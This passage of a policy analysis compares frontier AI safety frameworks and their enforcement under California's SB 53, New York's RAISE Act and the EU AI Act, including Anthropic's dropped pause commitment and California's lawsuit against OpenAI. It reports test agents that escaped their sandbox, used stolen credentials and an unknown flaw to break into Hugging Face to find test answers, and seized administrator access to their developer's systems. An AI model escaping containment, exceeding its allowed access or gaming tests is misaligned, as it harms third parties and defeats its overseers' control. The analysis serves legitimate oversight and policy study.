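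The added coverage can be thin. OpenAI's framework describes three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its work on manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The Code requires tiers for manipulation, so either the fuller version for the AI Office includes them or OpenAI has not yet met the requirement.

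OpenAI's wording gives the incentive argument some support. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it "may solicit" input from outside experts and "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations. The Code is much firmer on both. But OpenAI also clearly commits in the framework not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level unless it adds measures that sufficiently reduce the risk. Unlike the April 2025 revision of the Preparedness Framework, this commitment makes no exception for a rival's release. It may be hard to enforce because OpenAI still decides what is acceptable, but a company trying to promise as little as possible could have left it out of a framework for California.

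### Why did Anthropic drop its promise to pause?

Anthropic had made the best-known promise to pause, but dropped it in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to maintain its ASL-3 protections, including filters for dangerous content, access controls and security against theft of the weights, whatever its competitors do. But stronger measures for future models, such as security against most state-backed thieves, became recommendations for the whole industry. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

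Its main reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) described three further difficulties:

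- Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.
- Governments had acted slowly, and the political climate had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth.
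- The strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company. A report by RAND, an American research organisation, had found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels so loosely that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy. According to Williams and Freund, the company also justified its new policy by saying that the old one gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

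The new version adds two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and will grade itself on. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, explain how large the company thinks the risks are and why it went ahead. In these reports, Anthropic must say if a model poses a significant risk, even if it adds little to the risk that rivals' models already pose. If this comparison with rivals is a major reason for proceeding, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

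Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the catastrophic risk, and it will delay until it matches their safety. The promise doesn't cover a close race with at least one careless competitor, where a commitment to stop would require the greatest sacrifice and perhaps matter the most.

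### What did the critics say?

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommended that Anthropic reverse course on version 3.0 of the policy.

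Williams and Freund also viewed the change negatively at first. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that admitting to high risk in a Risk Report would attract far less attention than a pause. They worried that the many companies that had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's would weaken them too, without adding the new reports. They also argued that Anthropic could have kept more promises that do not depend on rivals, such as minimum spending on its safety goals. They wrote that if collective action was the problem, the company should be pushing harder for regulation.

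Williams and Freund became more positive after studying the details, partly because the old promise had never been unconditional. Since the second version, a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest retreat to a promise it would not keep.

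Honesty gives a company good reason to admit that a promise is weak, but less reason to drop it, because the company may work harder to keep a promise even if it might eventually break it. Anthropic credits its old policy with pushing it to develop better filters against chemical and biological misuse, which it needed to meet its own standard.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". This reasoning suggests that Anthropic withdrew its promise because the law was too weak to protect it, not because the law was too strict. SB 53 lets each competitor choose its own limits, so it does little to solve a collective action problem. A rule on halting that applied to every leading developer might have made the promise easier to keep.

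The duty to comply is also an unlikely cause because Anthropic had separated its voluntary policy from its legal framework two months earlier. The Attorney General could perhaps argue that the voluntary policy counts as a framework too, since it describes protocols for managing catastrophic risk. But Anthropic had clearly named the other document as its framework, and it says in the policy that it does not use California's definition of catastrophic risk. Anthropic therefore had little to fear from SB 53 if it left the promise to pause in the voluntary policy and later broke it.

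### How do the frameworks score?

Stelling and colleagues, of the nonprofit SaferAI, produced the most detailed scores. They rated each of the twelve companies from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped the criteria into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governance. One researcher initially scored the first three areas and another scored governance. Two more then checked the scores for consistency.

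Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42 with 24%, though SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. Cohere came last with 8%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

These scores measure what companies have written rather than what they do, and the benchmark is deliberately ambitious. The Future of Life Institute uses broader judgements. The table compares the results for five leading developers, using only evidence from before SB 53 took effect.

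| Company | Overall score, Stelling and colleagues | Framework grade, December 2025, Future of Life Institute | Status under the Seoul commitments, November 2025, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | Published and substantially implemented |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | Published, implementation in progress |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | Published, extent of implementation unclear |
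| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | Published, extent of implementation unclear |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | Published and substantially implemented |

xAI's good result in the last column relies on its own answers to a survey. It is also easier for a company to implement most of a framework that promises little, so this measure could reward exactly the kind of vagueness that the incentive argument predicts.

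None of these studies scores frameworks against SB 53 or the Code. The December 2025 edition of METR's comparison mentions guidance from the AI Act, but it describes what the policies have in common and does not grade them. Stelling and colleagues note that their criteria resemble parts of the Code and suggest later researchers could match the two more closely.

### Can the law explain the changes since?

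The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks by summer 2026, as American and European compliance deadlines approached. This is the best evidence that binding rules lead companies to write more. The institute also found that the frameworks had "weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clarity about who makes decisions. A company could have written more about the required topics while avoiding promises that a prosecutor could easily test.

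Companies faced other pressures besides the deadlines that year. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework after the attack on Hugging Face and the evidence about Astra. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. These changes would strengthen OpenAI's promises, but they followed incidents, and the company has not made clear whether they will become part of its legal framework.

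A better test would score each company's framework from before SB 53 and its compliance document from afterwards on the same 65 criteria, then compare the change with the change at companies too small for the duty to apply. Stelling and colleagues kept their method fixed so that others could track such changes. The answer would still be rough because there are only a handful of large frontier developers. Researchers would also have to score the voluntary documents separately to see whether promises had disappeared or only moved into documents the law does not cover.

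## Who enforces the rules, and what has enforcement shown so far?

No authority enforces the Seoul commitments, so nonprofits such as METR and the Future of Life Institute check them, relying largely on what companies choose to reveal. The later rules give this job to public authorities: the AI Office in the EU, the Attorney General in California, and the Attorney General and a new state office in New York.

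These authorities have had little time to act. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, the EU's enforcement powers began in August, and the RAISE Act is not yet in force. By early December, no authority appeared to have fined a company under any of the three laws. The evidence so far comes mainly from one accusation by a watchdog, one cyberattack by a company's own models, and California's and the EU's responses to that attack.

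### The AI Office's powers

Providers' duties under the AI Act began in August 2025, but for the first year the European Commission could not investigate providers, order corrections or impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) confirms that these powers began on 2 August 2026. The Commission had proposed delaying the Act's rules on "high-risk" AI systems, but according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, that delay does not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

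The Commission can fine a company just for refusing to provide information, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. So the maximum fine, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, backs up the AI Office's questions as well as its demands for changes. The percentage is the higher figure for any company with a turnover above €500 million:

€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million

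The Commission adopted detailed procedures two weeks before its powers began. Sorainen (2026), a Baltic law firm, reports that the procedures cover how the Commission evaluates a model, including through an API (the interface that lets other software use the model). Without them, a provider could have challenged an evaluation on procedural grounds.

Staffing is a weaker point. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) puts the number at 38. The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter had wanted 100, and a Pour Demain report cited by Lawfare recommends at least 160 by 2030. A few dozen people can probably question the leading developers, but they would struggle to evaluate several models at once,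 especially if providers contested the results.

### Signatories and non-signatories

Nine of the 20 Seoul companies appear on the European Commission's list of signatories to the Code: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and, for the safety chapter only, xAI. The eleven not listed are Meta, Nvidia, Inflection AI, Magic, Samsung, Naver, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute and the Chinese developers Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai. Some may have no model on the EU market that poses systemic risk, in which case the safety chapter would not apply to them.

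The list also includes 13 companies that did not sign at Seoul, such as Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and ServiceNow. Signing probably changes little about safety for many of them, because the Commission says the safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers with the most advanced models.

The AI Office can still act against companies that have not signed the Code, but they have to show compliance differently. If a signatory releases a model without outside testing, the Office can cite the Code's rule on independent evaluators and ask which exception applied. Meta, which has not signed the Code, would instead have to show that its own methods meet the broad duties in Article 55. That gives Meta more freedom to choose its methods but less certainty that the Office will accept them.

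Signatories may also have more influence over how the Code is interpreted, because they belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that aims to make sure everyone applies it consistently. This influence could be valuable because much of the Code depends on words such as "appropriate".

### The state authorities

In California, only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53. The penalties depend on the severity of the violation and can reach $1 million for each one. A large frontier developer can be penalized for failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited misleading statement, failing to report a critical safety incident, or not following its own framework. The Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports but cannot fine developers that fail to send them.

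New York's RAISE Act lists the same violations, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act gives private individuals no right to sue over a violation.

New York's new office can make rules and will keep a register of large frontier developers. Each developer must renew its entry every two years, or sooner if the details change or it transfers ownership of a model. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer must name only owners of at least 50%.

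The office will publish a list of the registered companies, without their contact details, so outsiders will no longer have to guess which companies count as large frontier developers. Funding from the developers should also make it easier for New York to hire specialists than if the legislature had to provide the money.

The office can fine $1,000 a day for failing to register, which would total $365,000 over a full year. It must leave violations of the main safety duties to the Attorney General.

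### What is the most a large company could pay?

The table shows the maximum penalties for a company with $50 billion in annual worldwide revenue.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Share of revenue | Time the company takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | $1.5 billion | 3% | 11 days |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | 0.006% | 32 minutes |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 0.002% | 11 minutes |
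| SB 53 | $1 million | 0.002% | 11 minutes |

California would have to prove 1,500 separate violations, each worth the maximum, to match one maximum EU fine. New York would need about 500.

The gap may be smaller in practice. The EU figure is a maximum, and a first offence by a cooperative company would probably bring a much smaller penalty. The state figures apply to each violation, and neither law specifies how to count violations. If a company skips a promised test and then releases three versions of the model, a court could find one violation or three. But even a high count would leave the state penalties far below the EU's.

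Fixed penalties also take the largest share of revenue from the smallest companies the laws cover. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2%, 100 times the share the larger company would pay.

### Did GPT-5.3-Codex break OpenAI's framework?

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about a month after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, described as the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had then failed to apply the safeguards its framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

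The safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said it had clarified the point in the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex. Its tests and internal experts had found that the model lacked this autonomy, so OpenAI considered the safeguards unnecessary.

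The critics disputed both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought the framework's wording was clear. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked long-range autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this ability and relied on substitutes.

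The dispute over wording matters more for the law. If a company can settle the meaning of its framework in a report published on release day, it can decide what it promised after seeing its test results. SB 53 already lets a company change its promise by publishing the modified framework and a justification. OpenAI could answer that it was explaining the framework, not modifying it. A court would have to decide which it was doing, and the law's good-faith exception would not clearly help OpenAI, because it covers misleading statements, not failures to comply.

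The factual dispute would be hard for any prosecutor to win, because proving a violation might require the Attorney General to show that a model had an ability its own developer could not measure reliably. A clearer framework, such as one that named a test and a score, would have avoided this problem.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no case over the release appears to have followed. The absence of a case does not show that OpenAI complied, because the office may have found the evidence weak or decided that a $1 million penalty did not justify a long lawsuit against a company with good lawyers.

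Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach embarrassing because SB 53 only requires a company to follow a safety plan that it chooses and can change, and to be honest about it. That description is fair, but the same freedom made the case difficult because OpenAI had written the rule it was accused of breaking. OpenAI published its separate Frontier Governance Framework three months later, so anyone making a similar accusation today would first have to show that the promise was in the document the law requires OpenAI to follow.

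### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models. The tests used agents, AI systems that can carry out tasks with little human direction, in a sandbox that should have kept them off the internet. Some of the agents escaped. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to California's complaint, about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, over roughly two and a half days.

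Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, for the Associated Press, that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face concluded that they had been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents gained access to five customer datasets. OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control of them until Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. It announced the incident on 21 July.

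The hack looks like the kind of event a law on frontier AI should cover, yet it fell outside SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement. Politico reported this in August, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The main reason is probably that the hack caused no injuries and no catastrophe, so it could count as a critical safety incident only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. That was arguable, since agents that can break into one company can presumably break into others, but OpenAI could have replied that stealing test answers was far from causing 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

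The EU's rules seem to have worked better at this stage. The news service Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the attack under the AI Act. The Code requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is hurt.

In August, OpenAI became the first major AI company to ask for changes to SB 53, a law it had once opposed. It wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It proposed defining these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

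The proposed definition fits the attack on Hugging Face well. But it would not cover agents that took over a third party's computers without touching confidential information, or agents that broke into only their own developer's systems. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges an instance of the second case, in which swarms of experimental agents obtained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. Agents with such access might be able to switch off the monitoring on which every other safeguard depends, so a better definition would include them.

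### California's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it oversees, on 16 November 2026. The complaint describes the attack as foreseeable and alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI had told the public that it tested its models in secure sandboxes and monitored them robustly, but according to the complaint, it missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents were escaping and misusing other people's resources.

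The state brought the case under two older laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers conduct that interferes with rights shared by a community, and governments have used such laws against polluters. California Attorney General Bonta's office announced the suit in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), arguing that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

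SB 53 seems to play no direct part in the complaint. The title page cites only the two older laws, and *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary on the forum LessWrong, lists no claim under SB 53. According to the summary, the state relies instead on public nuisance, deception and unfairness. The omission is revealing because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state rely on a breach of almost any other law as an "unlawful" practice, so Bonta could have added a breach of SB 53 if his office had thought it had a good case for one.

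OpenAI's own policies serve as evidence in this case. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which supports the claim that its public assurances were misleading. Under SB 53, breaking the framework would itself be a violation, even if the company had misled nobody. In this case, the state has to connect the broken policy to a deceptive statement or an unfair practice.

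The older laws also offer remedies that SB 53 lacks, as the table shows.

| | SB 53 | The laws California used |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation for each defendant |
| Court order to change safety practices | None | Requested |
| Surrender of profits from the conduct | None | Requested |
| Main thing to prove | Breach of a listed duty | An unlawful, unfair or deceptive practice, or a public nuisance |

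The lower penalty could turn out to be higher or lower overall, depending on how the court counts. OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted once against each of the two defendants, the maximum would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That is less than a single maximum penalty under SB 53. But if the court counted every customer who relied on a misleading statement, a million such customers would bring the maximum to $5 billion. The court would be unlikely to do so, but the possibility gives OpenAI a stronger reason to settle than SB 53 would.

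The court order Bonta is seeking is probably the most important remedy. It would make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and fix whatever is causing the nuisance. In principle, a judge could require secure sandboxes, constant monitoring or a pause in certain tests, none of which could be ordered under SB 53. But Vinyas notes that the request is rather vague. A commenter on the post also points out that the case may move too slowly to matter unless the state asks for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies before the trial.

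OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out one company over a problem that every major AI developer had identified. The objection has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days after OpenAI did. But other companies' failures do not show that OpenAI took adequate care, and 700 agents attacking another company for more than two days is a serious failure. Pusateri also pointed to OpenAI's stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack.

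### Access to information

The lawsuit is partly about what OpenAI has refused to reveal. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged at least 80 incidents to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. Bonta's office served a subpoena on 30 September. The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering the office's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the complaint describes this as repeated obstruction. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office.

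These are allegations, and a court may disagree. But the numbers suggest a weakness in any rule that relies on companies to decide which incidents deserve attention. OpenAI could have kept most of the 80 incidents to itself without breaking SB 53, assuming nobody was hurt and none materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

Vinyas compares California's suit against OpenAI with those of Florida, Texas and a group of eight states that sued on 14 October. Most of the other suits focus on ChatGPT users, whom OpenAI allegedly misled by hiding the incidents, while California's focuses on the owners of the systems the agents attacked and on the wider public. Some of the other states want OpenAI to disclose incidents, and others want it to stop evaluating or developing new models until third parties have verified its safeguards.

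That last demand is close to paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, but stricter in one way, because outsiders would decide whether the safeguards were good enough. Legislators in California and New York omitted a duty to halt from their frontier AI laws, and prosecutors elsewhere are now trying to get courts to impose one.

On 12 November a coalition of online safety and consumer organisations sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Only the Attorney General can enforce SB 53, so the coalition has to rely on other laws.

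### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, found the Office's earlier approach very cooperative and thought the requests showed that it now expected companies to be ready. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

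Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed to Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the requests to AI developers were the first use of the new powers and covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) puts the number of recipients at more than 30 but gives a later date, 1 September. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which may partly meet the demand that the drafters of the Code's safety chapter made a year earlier.

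The Commission's tone hardened on 11 September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier, asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not previously spoken publicly of a recall in connection with specific incidents.

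In October, Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the attack on Hugging Face and a separate case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office had decided that the documents the companies provided voluntarily were not enough, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting. California's complaint makes much the same criticism of OpenAI. Both authorities have therefore concluded that voluntary openness of the kind promised at Seoul did not tell them what they needed to know, at least after something had gone wrong.

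It is less certain that the EU can go beyond asking questions. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the doubt whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test. The arguments turn on two articles:

- Article 2 excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market. OpenAI's agents ran on experimental models, which favours the company.
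- Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. This favours the Commission, because the duty would mean little if it ignored everything that happened in the laboratory.

Article 2 also makes an exception for testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test counted as real-world testing once the agents reached the internet, though the drafters probably had planned trials in mind. Its case would be easier if the agents ran on a version of a model already on sale in Europe, since OpenAI would then clearly have had legal duties for that model.

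According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission was still questioning the two companies in late November, and civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement. So far, the AI Office has shown that it will demand information quickly and threaten further action, but not that it will make a large provider change how it develops a model.

### Could federal law override the states?

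Congress could override the two state laws before anyone tests them properly. Under the US Constitution, a federal law can displace state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. Many in the AI industry want a single national rule instead of 50 different ones.

Congress has so far declined to ban state AI regulation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban from a budget bill. In November, supporters tried to put a similar provision into the annual defence bill. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general objected, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Congress passed the defence bill without the provision.

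President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome could also lose some federal funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needs a court or Congress to block these laws. SB 53 took effect on schedule a few weeks after the order, and Governor Hochul signed New York's amended law in March.

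Mills reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September 2026 that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At that rate, the penalty for a single violation would exceed California's maximum on the fifth day and New York's on the thirteenth. After a year it could reach $91 million, about 90 times California's maximum. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, that is about 0.18% of revenue, well below the EU's maximum of 3%.

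The other proposal was a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and that Politico published in October. It would let the federal government block a model only if it convinced a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act give their states no such power, so the draft is stronger on this point. But it would also override some state laws. Anthropic said this part was not precise enough and that the company would rewrite it.

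A clause that displaced only state laws on frontier AI would end the duties to write and follow a framework, but it might not stop California's suit against OpenAI, because it rests on laws that apply to every business. A broader clause covering any state action over AI development could stop the suit as well. The attorneys general seem to have had this distinction in mind in 2025, when they defended their freedom to use existing laws as well as to create new ones.

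New York's law offers a less drastic way to avoid duplication. If a federal incident-reporting rule is at least as strict as the state's, the new office can let developers follow the federal rule and send New York a copy of each report. Congress could do something similar for frameworks by setting a national minimum and letting states go further. If Congress instead removed the state duties without replacing them, American developers' frameworks would again be voluntary at home, and the only binding duties on their most capable models would come from selling in Europe.
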